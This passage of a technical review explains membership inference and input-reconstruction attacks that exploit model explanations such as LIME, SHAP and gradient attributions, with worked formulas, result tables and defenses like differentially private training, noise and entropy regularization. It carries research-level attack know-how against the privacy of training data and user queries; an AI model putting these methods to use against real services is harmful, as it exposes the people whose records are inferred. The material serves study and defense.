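The Purchase result is no evidence that LIME is safer than other methods, because the gradient attack failed there too. The Texas result is better evidence, because the gradient revealed membership and LIME did not, even with the best possible threshold. The gradient attack did better on these small Texas models than on the large ones, and Shokri and colleagues could not explain why.

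The number of repetitions is a smaller problem than the small training sets or the fact that the attack on LIME used only the variance of the scores. Twenty runs with 2,000 records each give 40,000 guesses, enough to detect an average accuracy of about 50.5% if the runs are independent.

Shokri and colleagues conjecture that LIME hides membership because its masked samples are unlike the training data, so scores computed from them may contain little information about the training records. They add that one could call this a flaw in the explanation. If a model has practically memorised a record's label, an accurate account of its behaviour at that record should reveal the memorisation.

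That argument is convincing if the explanation is meant to describe the model at a single point. But LIME describes a neighbourhood, and a wide neighbourhood can average out the effect of a single record even if every sample in it is realistic. Repeating the attack with realistic masked samples would help to separate the effect of unrealistic samples from that of neighbourhood width.

The variance test may also be poorly suited to SHAP. It uses small scores as a sign of membership, which makes sense for gradients, but SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the base value, so a more confident prediction usually requires larger scores. For example, the flu patient's sneezing had a gradient close to zero but a large score under a masking method. LIME's total also roughly follows the prediction, so the same problem could affect it. Later attacks did get positive results with LIME and SHAP,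 but they did so by altering the regions with the highest or lowest scores.

### What the explanation added

Whether releasing the explanation made matters worse depends on its marginal leakage, which Oksuz and colleagues write as

$$\Delta = M(A \mid o, e, K, Q) - M(A \mid o, K, Q),$$

where $M$ is a measure of success such as accuracy or the TPR at a fixed FPR, $A$ is the attacker, $o$ the prediction output, $e$ the explanation, $K$ the attacker's background knowledge and $Q$ the number of queries allowed.

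Shokri and colleagues made this kind of comparison by training attack networks on combinations of the explanation, the prediction and the loss. Each combination did only as well as its strongest source, and they found no evidence that the explanation helped an attacker who already had the loss. By this measure, the gradient's marginal leakage was about zero whenever the attacker had a better source.

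The logistic example shows why this can happen. The gradient is $p(1-p)w$, so its variance is $p^2(1-p)^2$ times the variance of the weights. The variance of the weights is the same for every record, so $p$ alone determines how the records rank on the variance test. This formula doesn't hold exactly for neural networks, but variance and confidence may still carry much of the same information.

How much an explanation helps an attacker infer membership depends on what else the service returns. If it returns only the label, the explanation can reveal how confident the model was. With SHAP, the attacker can add the base value and the scores to get the exact probability. SHAP values could therefore help an attacker much more when the service returns only labels than when it already returns probabilities.

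Shokri and colleagues also measured only average accuracy, so their comparison doesn't rule out a gain for a few records.

### Comparing each record with itself

Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data*, dealt with the variation between images by giving each record its own standard of comparison. They adapted the likelihood-ratio attack, which Carlini and colleagues had developed for the model's loss. It works as follows:

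1. The attacker trains many shadow models, some with the record in question and some without it.
2. For each shadow model, the attacker computes the record's attribution and reduces it to a single number $s$. This can be the variance, the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute scores) or the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares).
3. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the numbers from models that trained on the record and another to the rest.
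4. The attacker obtains the record's attribution from the target and computes

$$\Lambda = \frac{p(s \mid \text{in})}{p(s \mid \text{out})}.$$

A high ratio means that the target's attribution looks more like those of models that trained on the record. Two invented images show the advantage over a single threshold, here an L1 norm of 5:

| | Norm if a member | Norm if not | Norm from target | Single threshold | Likelihood ratio |
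|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain image | 2.0 ± 0.3 | 3.0 ± 0.5 | 3.0 | Member | 0.006, so non-member |
| Busy image | 8 ± 1 | 12 ± 2 | 8 | Non-member | 15, so member |

Huang and colleagues tested the attack on vision transformers, a type of neural network for images. The networks had already been trained on a large public collection, and the researchers tried to identify the images used in a second round of training, called fine-tuning. For each of five datasets, they trained every model on 10,000 images chosen at random from 20,000. Each attack used 32 shadow models, and the results are averages over 33 runs.

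The four attribution methods all used gradients. Input × gradient multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, and saliency takes the gradient's absolute value. The other two were integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP. Gradient SHAP approximates SHAP values by averaging gradients at random points between the input and a baseline and multiplying them by the difference between the input and the baseline. The four methods did not include LIME or Kernel SHAP.

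The table gives the TPR of the L1 attack at an FPR of 0.1%, where guessing would also give 0.1%:

| Dataset | Input × gradient | Integrated gradients | Gradient SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.3% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.2% | – | 0.3% |
| Food 101 | 20.3% | 4.4% | 0.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

With 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, the first CIFAR-10 figure means the attack would correctly flag about 930 members and wrongly flag 10 non-members. With Gradient SHAP, it would correctly flag about 60 members and wrongly flag 10 non-members. Saliency gave similar results to input × gradient. The Food 101 figure of 20.3% is unstable, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points between runs.

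With input × gradient explanations, the older variance threshold identified only 0.12% of CIFAR-10 members, barely more than guessing. Keeping the variance but switching to likelihood ratios raised this to 2.5%, and using the L1 norm as well raised it to 9.3%. The AUC rose much less, from 0.56 to 0.61 and then 0.64, so most of the improvement came from identifying a small group of members with high confidence.

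Huang and colleagues also compared their attack with a likelihood-ratio attack on the model's loss. On CIFAR-10, the loss attack reached a TPR of 5.4%, compared with 9.3% for the L1 attack. This suggests that attributions can provide membership information beyond the loss, contrary to the earlier finding. But the comparison covers only one dataset, one model and one attribution method, and it uses the explanation in place of the loss, which leaves open whether combining the two would work better.

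They describe the attack as not requiring the record's true label, which is correct only for the query to the target. In the first step, the attacker trains shadow models on the record and its label. Shokri and colleagues had decided against thresholds for individual records for this reason. The attacker would have to know the label or guess it, perhaps from the target's prediction.

The Gradient SHAP results are also weak evidence about SHAP in general. Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025), in *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, group SHAP with LIME as perturbation-based (masking) methods, but Gradient SHAP doesn't mask features. Huang and colleagues used five random points per explanation, so sampling noise may have hidden part of the signal. If so, a more accurate estimate of the same values could leak more.

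### Training with differential privacy

Huang and colleagues then tested whether differential privacy during fine-tuning would stop the attack. Differential privacy limits the influence of any single record on the trained model. A randomised training procedure $T$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[T(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[T(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

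A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection, and $\delta$ allows a small probability of failure. To provide this protection, the procedure rescales each record's gradient to limit its size and adds random noise at every training step. These are gradients of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, not the gradients used as explanations.

An attribution computed only from the trained model has the same guarantee, because the computation doesn't use the training data again. But if Kernel SHAP uses training records as background data, it reads those records directly, so private training of the model doesn't protect them.

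The table shows test accuracy and the TPR of the L1 attack on input × gradient, again at an FPR of 0.1%. These attacks used 16 shadow models:

| $\varepsilon$ | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 TPR | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 96.1% | 8.95% | 80.1% | 2.25% |
| 8 | 96.6% | 0.40% | 84.3% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 96.5% | 0.19% | 80.9% | 0.12% |
| 1 | 96.2% | 0.19% | 77.3% | 0.13% |

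The attack almost stopped working, and some of the private models were more accurate than the ordinary one, apparently because the noise reduced overfitting. On the SVHN house-number dataset, however, accuracy fell from 91.6% to 88.9% at $\varepsilon = 8$ and to 84.1% at $\varepsilon = 1$. Whether private training preserves accuracy therefore depends on the task.

The definition also limits every membership attack to a TPR of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its FPR, plus $\delta$. At an FPR of 0.1% and $\varepsilon = 1$, the limit is about 0.27% plus $\delta$. At the same FPR and $\varepsilon = 8$, it is about 298% plus $\delta$, which guarantees nothing. The low TPR measured at $\varepsilon = 8$ shows only that this attack failed, and a better one might succeed.

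Huang and colleagues left Gradient SHAP out of these results because the attack on it had hardly worked even without private training. They also did not test whether private training makes the explanations less useful.

### Reconstructing the input from Shapley values

An explanation can also reveal the record it explains. This differs from membership inference because the record need not have been in the training data. Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022), in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, consider a loan applicant who receives a report containing Shapley values but not the original data. Someone who obtains the report tries to work out the applicant's income, age and other features.

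In the earlier heating-bill model, with $0.50 per square metre and an average home of 80 square metres, someone who sees that a home's size got a score of $20 can calculate its size as $80 + 20/0.50 = 120$ square metres. For other models the attacker has to learn the relationship by querying the service, and Luo and colleagues describe two ways to do this:

- An attacker who has similar records sends them to the service, collects their Shapley values, and trains a neural network to predict the records from the values.
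- An attacker without such records sends random inputs. For each feature, the attacker finds the inputs whose Shapley value is close to the one in the report and averages their feature values. If these values are too spread out, the attacker gives up on that feature.

Luo and colleagues tested both attacks on explanation tools from Google, Microsoft and IBM, with all features scaled between 0 and 1. With 100 queries, the first attack had an average error of about 0.10. The second recovered between 28% and 95% of the features, depending on the dataset and model, with an average error of about 0.14. Important features were easier to recover, because changing them changes the Shapley value more.

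The first attack worked much less well on other explanations. For a neural network trained on the Adult data, the average errors were:

| Source of the reconstruction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.077 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.153 |
| LIME | 0.188 |
| Random guess | 0.193 |

With LIME, the attack did almost no better than guessing. Luo and colleagues think this is because the relationship between features and scores is less stable from one record to another. They designed the attack for Shapley values and say it would need changes to suit other methods.

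Reducing overfitting does not prevent reconstruction. When Luo and colleagues trained networks with dropout, which reduces overfitting by randomly switching off neurons during training, the attacks generally became more accurate because the model's output changed more smoothly with its input. Differentially private training doesn't prevent reconstruction either, because it protects the training records and not the customer's query. Applying differential privacy to the query would make the explanations useless, because customers with different records would have to receive nearly the same one.

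## Inferring membership by altering the regions an explanation ranks

An attacker can also use an attribution to decide which parts of an image to alter, then try to infer membership from how the model's confidence changes. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Please Tell Me More*, tested this attack with seven explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME. It worked with all seven, even LIME, for which the 2019 variance test had done no better than guessing. But a version that used no explanation worked nearly as well on one of the main datasets.

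### From a ranking to a curve

The attack turns the deletion test for checking explanations into a source of evidence about membership:

1. The attacker trains a shadow model and sets aside other images as its non-members.
2. For each image, the attacker obtains an attribution and ranks the pixels by their scores.
3. The attacker alters a growing percentage of the pixels, starting with the highest-ranked, and records how far the model's confidence has dropped at each percentage. The attacker then does the same starting with the lowest-ranked pixels.
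4. The attacker keeps the points on these curves that best separate the shadow model's members from its non-members.
5. The attacker trains a neural network to recognise members from those points, the image's loss and its class.
6. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 on the target model and gives the results to the trained network.

Liu and colleagues also query the model on augmented copies of each image, because training normally includes such copies.

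In step 3, Liu and colleagues set each altered pixel to a weighted average of its neighbours, with a little noise, because painting the pixels black would make the image look unlike any training image. If several neighbouring pixels are altered, their values depend on each other and are the solution to a system of linear equations. For two altered pixels $a$ and $b$ in a row between values of 0.2 and 0.8, the equations are $a = (0.2 + b)/2$ and $b = (a + 0.8)/2$, which give $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.6$.

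They also adjust the ranking so that the altered areas form smoother patterns. A pixel's priority is

$$I = g - \lambda\,\text{TV},$$

where $g$ is its attribution score, TV is the sum of its absolute differences from the eight surrounding pixels, and $\lambda$ sets how much smoothness counts.

Step 4 uses Welch's t-test, which compares the average confidence drop of members, $\bar m$, with that of non-members, $\bar n$:

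$$t = \frac{\bar m - \bar n}{\sqrt{s_m^2/k_m + s_n^2/k_n}}.$$

Here $s_m^2$ and $s_n^2$ are the variances of the drops, and $k_m$ and $k_n$ are the numbers of images. The value of $t$ can be large even when one point on the curve can't reliably identify a member. Suppose the average drop is 0.50 for 10,000 members and 0.45 for 10,000 non-members, with a standard deviation of 0.30 in both groups. Then $t$ is about 12, which is very strong evidence that the averages differ, but a threshold on this drop alone would have an AUC of only about 0.55, so the attack has to combine many weak signals.

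### Why members lose more confidence

The model's confidence drops more for members than for non-members when the attacker alters the top-ranked pixels. Liu and colleagues found this even among images with a loss below 0.01, so the model gave the correct class a probability above 99%. An attack that uses only the loss can hardly tell members from non-members among these images. For this comparison, Liu and colleagues ranked the pixels with Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from one of the network's internal layers.

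They suggest that the model relies more heavily on a few key features when it classifies a member. Two invented images show how this could produce the curves. Both have log odds of 6, but the member gets 5 from one region and 1 from another, while the non-member gets 3.5 and 2.5:

| | Original confidence | Without the top region | Without the bottom region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member | 0.998 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
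| Non-member | 0.998 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

The member loses more when the top region goes and less when the bottom region goes, which is why the attack uses both orders.

*Membership Inference Attack with Partial Features* (2025) offers some independent support for this idea. It studies attackers who know only some of a record's features, and suggests that important features are more likely to activate patterns the model has memorised. However, once the attacker knew enough features, a random selection could work better than the most important ones.

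Liu and colleagues' evidence for the mechanism is weaker. They explained two models' predictions on the same CIFAR-100 images, which only one of the models had trained on, and compared the maps on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity was 0.72 for SHAP and 0.34 for LIME. But any two separately trained models may give different maps, and LIME's random masks add further differences. The comparison would need a baseline from two models that had both trained on the images.

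Their finding also seems to contradict earlier attacks based on the idea that members resist adversarial changes better than non-members, such as *OSLO* (Peng et al., 2024). Both can be true because the changes are different. Slight noise across a whole image leaves the key features recognisable, so a confident prediction survives, whereas replacing the top-ranked pixels removes those features. This explanation is plausible but untested, because Liu and colleagues did not apply both kinds of change to the same images.

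### Results with LIME and SHAP

Liu and colleagues trained the target model, a ResNet-18 image classifier, on 10,000 CIFAR-100 images and tested it against 10,000 non-members. It classified every training image correctly, and 45.4% of the non-members. With overfitting this severe, a crude attack that guesses "member" whenever the model is right would already be 77.3% accurate.

The table gives the AUC and the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. In the first pair of columns the explanations came from the target itself. In the second pair they came from the attacker's shadow model, although the attacker still measured confidence on the target:

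| Explanation | AUC, target's | TPR, target's | AUC, shadow's | TPR, shadow's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.938 | 5.2% | 0.915 | 3.7% |
| VarGrad | 0.940 | 4.3% | 0.926 | 2.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.932 | 4.5% | 0.917 | 3.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.938 | 5.0% | 0.931 | 2.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.938 | 4.9% | 0.929 | 3.2% |
| SHAP | 0.939 | 4.5% | 0.931 | 2.2% |
| LIME | 0.940 | 4.3% | 0.919 | 2.2% |

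VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of the image, and Grad-CAM++ refines Grad-CAM. Oksuz and colleagues summarise the attack with AUCs of about 0.915 to 0.931 and TPRs of 2.2% to 3.7%. Those figures come from the shadow-model version, so they understate how well the attack works on a service that releases its own explanations.

Four older attacks that used only the model's output reached TPRs of 0.2% to 0.5% and AUCs of 0.70 to 0.73. Part of that gap came from the augmented copies. When Liu and colleagues let two of the older attacks use augmented copies too, the attacks' TPRs rose to 0.8% and 1.1% and their AUCs to 0.904 and 0.853.

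The attack also still worked when the attacker's data differed from the target's. In one test with Grad-CAM, the target model was trained on CIFAR-10 and the shadow model on ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes. The TPR fell only from 1.2% to 1.0%.

Liu and colleagues conclude that more accurate explanations may leak more, because SmoothGrad did best on their test of explanation quality and also gave the highest TPR. But that test measures how the model's accuracy changes as pixels are removed in ranked order, which is almost what the attack measures, so the two results would be expected to agree. The TPRs are also close together, so this is weak evidence for a general trade-off between explanation accuracy and privacy.

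### The same attack without an explanation

To find out how much the explanations contributed, Liu and colleagues divided each image into segments with quickshift, LIME's default algorithm, and altered a selected percentage of the segments without consulting any explanation. The rest of the attack stayed the same. The table compares its TPR at an FPR of 0.1% with those of the older attacks and of the version that used the target's own explanations:

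| Dataset | Best of four older attacks | No explanation | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5% | 3.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| CINIC-10 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| GTSRB | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.9% |

On CIFAR-100, most of the improvement over the older attacks came from altering the image repeatedly and combining the results. The attack without explanations had an AUC of 0.935, compared with 0.940 with LIME and 0.939 with SHAP. The marginal leakage in TPR was 0.4 percentage points for LIME and 0.6 for SHAP.

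Those gains are too small to be certain. An FPR of 0.1% allows only 10 false alarms among 10,000 non-members, so a few unusual images can change the threshold and therefore the TPR. Even with a fixed threshold, a TPR of about 4% measured on 10,000 members has a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset, had only 1,500 non-members, and 0.1% of them is one or two images.

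The best evidence that the explanations helped comes from CINIC-10, a dataset that adds ImageNet pictures to CIFAR-10. On it, the attack without explanations had the same TPR as the best older attack, while LIME and SHAP raised the TPR to about four times that level. AUC rose less, from 0.804 to 0.820 with LIME and to 0.846 with SHAP.

The explanation-free attack altered whole segments, whereas the main attack ranked individual pixels, so the two differ in the unit altered as well as in the use of an explanation. A separate test on CIFAR-100 altered randomly selected pixels instead of ranked ones and gave a TPR of 3.4%. Ranking the pixels with LIME raised the TPR by 0.9 percentage points, with SHAP by 1.1 and with Grad-CAM by 1.6.

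Liu and colleagues also treat the weaker results with shadow-model explanations as evidence of what the target's explanations reveal. This argument is weak, because the attack using shadow-model explanations from LIME or SHAP had a TPR of 2.2%, lower than either version that used no explanation. One possible cause is that the attack network learned from curves in which the explanation and the confidences came from the same model, but then had to judge curves in which they came from different models.

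The attack's curves can also strengthen attacks that need more computation. In *Membership Inference Attacks by Exploiting Loss Trajectory*, Y. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) train a copy of the target and track an image's loss through the stages of that training. Without explanations, their attack reached a TPR of 5.8% on CIFAR-100, higher than any of the seven methods in the main experiment. Adding the curves raised it to 16.3% with LIME and 15.7% with SHAP. On CIFAR-10, adding the curves to the likelihood-ratio attack raised its TPR from 1.1% to 2.6% with 16 shadow models, but only from 7.2% to 8.3% with 256. These comparisons show the value of the curves as a whole. Isolating the explanation's contribution would also require testing curves made by altering regions in random order.

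### What a flagged record means

Precision is the share of flagged records that really are members. If a share $r$ of the records the attacker checks are members,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r \cdot \text{TPR}}{r \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-r)\cdot\text{FPR}}.$$

With an FPR of 0.1%, the CIFAR-100 results give:

| Attack | TPR | Precision if half are members | Precision if 1% are members |
|---|---|---|---|
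| Best of four older attacks | 0.5% | 83.3% | 5% |
| Seven methods, shadow model's explanations | 2.2–3.7% | 95.7–97.4% | 18–27% |
| No explanation | 3.9% | 97.5% | 28% |
| LIME, target's explanations | 4.3% | 97.7% | 30% |
| SHAP, target's explanations | 4.5% | 97.8% | 31% |

Suppose an attacker checks 100,000 images, of which 1,000 are members. With SHAP, the attack flags 45 members and 99 non-members, so it misses 955 members, and more than two-thirds of the images it flags are non-members. A flagged image is still about 31 times as likely to be a member as one picked at random. Without any explanation, the attack would flag 39 members and 99 non-members.

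These figures assume the attacker can set the threshold to give an FPR of exactly 0.1%. In practice, the attacker has to choose the threshold using shadow models, and the target model may behave differently. If the true FPR were 0.2% and the TPR stayed at 4.5%, precision with 1% members would fall from 31% to 19%.

### When the service returns only labels

The attack needs the model's confidence after every alteration. If a service returns only the label, the attacker can estimate the confidence by altering a record many times and counting how often the label stays the same. Choquette-Choo and colleagues did this without using explanations, adding random noise to continuous features and flipping binary features at random. They also measured the distance to the decision boundary, which takes more queries, and found that this worked at least as well as an attack with access to the full prediction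 vector. Xu and Tan (2023) caution in *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* that the measured distance depends strongly on the random image where the search starts.

Allana and colleagues report that Shapley values can improve label-only attacks. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attack Based on Model Explanation*, Ma, Zhai and colleagues (2024) use feature importance to choose which neighbouring inputs to send to the model. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the attacker approximates the model's confidence from how consistently it labels these neighbours, using at most 500 queries.

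A calculation with invented numbers shows why the choice of neighbours could matter. Most of the 3,072 values in a small image have little effect on its label, so random noise might leave the label unchanged for 99% of a member's neighbours and 98% of a non-member's. With 500 queries for each image, that difference is only about 1.3 standard errors, too small to rely on. If the attacker alters important features instead, the label might stay the same for 80% of a member's neighbours and 60% of a non-member's, a difference of about 7 standard errors. But ranking the features with LIME's default of 1,000 masked samples per image would itself exceed the 500-query limit, so the attacker would have to use fewer samples or explain a model of their own.

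Ma and colleagues gain further precision by judging only the records they estimate to be especially vulnerable, which they call "forgettable". Selecting records is an older idea than attacks that use explanations. *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (2018) looks for records with few close neighbours, because a model trained on a very similar record may behave as if it had trained on the record in question. The attacker can select these records with reference models before querying the target.

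An attack's true positive rate (TPR) depends on whether it is calculated over the members the attacker selects or over all members. Suppose the training set has 10,000 members, and the attacker selects 500 of them for judgement and correctly flags 200. The TPR is 40% among the selected members but 2% among all members. The 40% figure is alarming for the people selected, but it is weak evidence of the risk to everyone else. Oksuz and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report how many records an attack covers, how it selects them, and whether a real attacker would have the information needed to make that selection.

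Attacks can also save queries without using explanations. Peng and colleagues' attack needs only one query per record. On CIFAR-100, its TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was at least 22 times that of earlier label-only attacks. *LoMime* (2026) describes an attacker who uses the target's answers to train a copy of it, then attacks the copy without querying the target again. On datasets including Purchase and Texas, training the copy took only as many queries as testing about 1% of the training records directly on the target. Attacks on the copy came within one percentage point of the accuracy of direct attacks. Measuring what feature importance adds to Ma and colleagues' attack would require comparing the attack with a version that uses random neighbours, on the same selected records and with the same number of queries (500).

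### Why LIME's scores failed but its ranking helped

Liu and colleagues also tried the older approach on their own image networks, training an attack network on the model's output together with the attribution scores. On CIFAR-100, its TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was 0.4% with either LIME or SHAP, compared with 0.5% for an older attack that used the output alone. The AUC rose from 0.718 to 0.788 with LIME and 0.798 with SHAP, but the scores did not help to identify individual members with few false alarms. The 2019 experiment's use of small models of shopping and hospital records therefore doesn't explain why its results were the opposite of Liu and colleagues'.

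They also tested whether a network could recognise members from the Grad-CAM maps alone. Its AUC was between 0.498 and 0.501 on all four datasets, no better than guessing. The maps mainly reflect what is in each picture, which varies far more than any trace of membership.

The newer attack instead uses the attribution ranking to choose which pixels to alter, then infers membership from the model's responses to the altered images. The ranking can be useful even if the scores look the same for members and non-members. Liu and colleagues describe one version as using "solely explanations" because it leaves out the loss on the original image. That version reached a TPR of 1.6% with LIME and 2.7% with SHAP. But its curves consist of the model's confidences on altered images, so someone who had only the explanation could not run it.

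The TPR with Grad-CAM fell from 5.0% to 3.1% when Liu and colleagues filled the altered pixels with the image's mean colour instead of neighbour averages. This fits the conjecture by Shokri and colleagues that unrealistic masked samples hide membership, but the test changed the attacker's alterations, not the samples LIME uses to compute its scores.

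## Reducing what explanations reveal about training data

Someone who has to release explanations from a model trained on private records can alter the explanations first, or train the model so that its explanations reveal less. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for the first approach. The tool attacks a model's explanations to measure how much they leak, then searches for versions that leak less.

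### An attack that uses only the explanation

The attack network receives only an image's attribution map, without the predicted label. The attacker trains it on maps computed from a shadow model for members and non-members of that model's training set. At first the attack hardly worked. On CIFAR-10, its true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate was 0.37% with LIME and 0.41% with SHAP.

Ben Hmida and colleagues then took the shadow model's non-members from a different distribution than its members, reasoning that a target's training data and other records may differ in the same way. They also ran the attack with 20 random seeds and kept the best result. The table compares its TPR at an FPR of 0.1% with that of Liu and colleagues' strongest version, which combined the curves from altered images with the loss trajectory:

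| Explanation and attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, DeepLeak | 10.3% | 10.5% | 21.5% |
| LIME, Liu and colleagues | 4.0% | 16.3% | 1.3% |
| SHAP, DeepLeak | 5.0% | 11.8% | 28.8% |
| SHAP, Liu and colleagues | 3.9% | 15.7% | 1.3% |

The paper's headline claim of "up to 74.9% more" leakage refers to this comparison with Liu and colleagues. The paper doesn't show the calculation, and 74.9% is not the largest increase. LIME's TPR on GTSRB is about 17 times that of the older attack, while on CIFAR-100 both methods did worse than the older attack. The two attacks were also tested on different models, since Liu and colleagues trained their CIFAR-100 target on 10,000 images and Ben Hmida and colleagues trained theirs on 50,000.

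The tool covers 15 explanation methods:

- Eight use gradients or similar backward passes: saliency maps, deconvolution, guided backpropagation, input × gradient, SmoothGrad, VarGrad, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.
- Three change the input and watch the output: SHAP, occlusion (sliding a patch over the image) and Anchors, which looks for a small set of features that is enough to keep the prediction the same.
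- The other four are Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, LIME and ProtoDash, which picks representative examples from a dataset.

Occlusion leaked the least, with true positive rates of 0.5% to 1.1%, and Anchors leaked the most, with 43% to 81%. If ProtoDash takes its examples from the training set, it shows training records directly to the user, so no attack is needed.

In the main experiment, the shadow model's training images were also in the target's training set. Few real attackers have a list of known members to train on. When Ben Hmida and colleagues kept the two sets separate on CIFAR-10, the TPR fell from 10.3% to 4.6% with LIME and stayed at about 5% with SHAP. The results with separate sets are better estimates of the risk from an outsider.

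Another possibility is that the attack detects the kind of image rather than membership. Its network was trained to separate members from images of a different kind, and a LIME or SHAP map shows the outlines of the patches, which depend on the image, not the model. If the non-members in the final test also came from a different source, the attack could recognise many of them even if the maps revealed nothing about which images the model was trained on.

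One result fits this suspicion. Ben Hmida and colleagues raised the CIFAR-100 model's test accuracy from 45% to 80%, which should make members harder to recognise, but the attack's TPR barely changed, from 10.5% to 9.9% with LIME and from 11.8% to 12.0% with SHAP. They conclude that leakage comes mainly from the explanation method, although elsewhere they say it correlates strongly with overfitting. Attacking a model trained on neither group of images would be a useful control, since any success could not come from membership.

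### Clipping, masking and noise

DeepLeak applies three changes, in this order, to the five gradient methods that have no settings of their own (saliency maps, deconvolution, guided backpropagation, input × gradient and DeepLIFT):

1. **Clipping** replaces any score above an upper limit with that limit, and any score below a lower limit with the lower one. Members then no longer stand out through a few extreme scores.
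2. **Masking** sets scores below a threshold to zero, which removes weak but consistent patterns.
3. **Noise** adds a random number from a normal distribution to every score, which hides small differences.

With invented scores for four pixels:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.02 | −0.40 |
| Clipped to between −0.25 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.02 | −0.25 |
| Scores below 0.05 set to zero | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
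| Noise added, standard deviation 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.06 | −0.11 |

Pixel D shows a side effect of the published algorithm. With a positive threshold, masking deletes all evidence against the prediction, however strong.

The software picks the limits, the threshold and the amount of noise by trying combinations, typically 20, and measuring the leakage and utility of each. Ben Hmida and colleagues use "sensitivity-calibrated" to mean that they tuned the noise by this trial and error. Differential privacy instead scales noise to a proven bound on how much one record can change the output. DeepLeak has no such bound, and the researchers acknowledge that it offers no formal guarantee.

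Most of the protection seems to come from the noise. On GTSRB, clipping alone cut the TPR for saliency maps from 5.5% to 1.7%, noise alone cut it to 0.13%, and all three steps together cut it to zero. For deconvolution, noise alone cut it to zero and all three steps together cut it to 0.13%. Masking alone also stopped the attack, but it made saliency maps more than twice as sensitive to small changes in the image.

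### Larger patches for LIME and SHAP

For LIME and SHAP, DeepLeak leaves the scores alone and changes how the software divides the image. It tunes the number of superpixels, which is 50 by default, and their compactness, which makes them more regular in shape. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, with differentially private training for comparison:

| Dataset | LIME, default | LIME, tuned | LIME, private training | SHAP, default | SHAP, tuned | SHAP, private training |
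|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.3% | 0.12% | 0.00% | 5.0% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.5% | 1.07% | 0.12% | 11.8% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| GTSRB | 21.5% | 0.13% | 18.5% | 28.8% | 0.29% | 8.2% |

With SHAP, using fewer patches reduced both leakage and utility, while making the patches more compact increased both. A CIFAR image has 1,024 pixels, so 50 patches average about 20 pixels each and 10 patches would average about 100. Larger patches give the attacker fewer separate scores and a coarser outline of the image. The number and compactness of patches also controlled the trade-off for LIME, but Ben Hmida and colleagues don't state the direction of either effect. They did not vary the number of masked samples, LIME's kernel width or the fill colour, so any of these might also affect the trade-off.

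The paper reports that the countermeasures cut leakage by 46.5% to 95% across all methods, with an average utility loss of at most 3.3%. Its individual results differ somewhat, ranging from a 54% reduction for Anchors on CIFAR-100 to 100% for several other methods.

The utility figure needs more care. Ben Hmida and colleagues measure utility by sensitivity, the most that an explanation $E$ changes when the image changes slightly:

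$$S(x) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le r} \|E(x+\delta) - E(x)\|.$$

They count a fall in sensitivity as a gain in utility, and by this measure LIME and SHAP both became slightly more useful after tuning. But a service that returned the same blank map for every image would have the best possible sensitivity, zero, without explaining anything.

The 3.3% is also an average over only the eight of the 45 combinations of method and dataset in which sensitivity rose, and the largest rise was 8.4%. Ben Hmida and colleagues considered a measure of how well an explanation predicts the model's output, but rejected it because its values differed too much between methods. They could still have used it to compare each method with itself before and after the change. Anyone who adopts these settings should therefore run the deletion test on the altered explanations.

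### Spreading SHAP values evenly during training

In *Privacy-Preserving Explainable AIoT Application via SHAP Entropy Regularization*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2025) change the model instead. They consider a smart-home system that forecasts a household's electricity use and explains each forecast by appliance. Large SHAP values for the kettle and the television every evening could reveal when people are at home. Sharma and colleagues also assume that explanations concentrated on a few features are a sign of memorised training records.

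Their method measures this concentration by entropy. It divides each feature's absolute SHAP value by the total to get shares $p_i$, computes

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

and trains the model to minimise its forecasting error plus $\lambda(\alpha - H)^2$. Here $\alpha$ is the target entropy and $\lambda$ sets how much the target counts. Four appliances with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% have an entropy of 0.94, and four equal shares have 1.39. The penalty therefore pushes the model to rely on its inputs more evenly, even if one appliance really is the best predictor.

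The experiments used hourly data from three British homes, with a separate model for each. Sharma and colleagues compared explanations of later, held-out hours with those of training hours:

| | Rank correlation, ordinary | Rank correlation, regularised | Forecast error, ordinary | Forecast error, regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House 1 | 0.289 | 0.241 | 0.124 | 0.138 |
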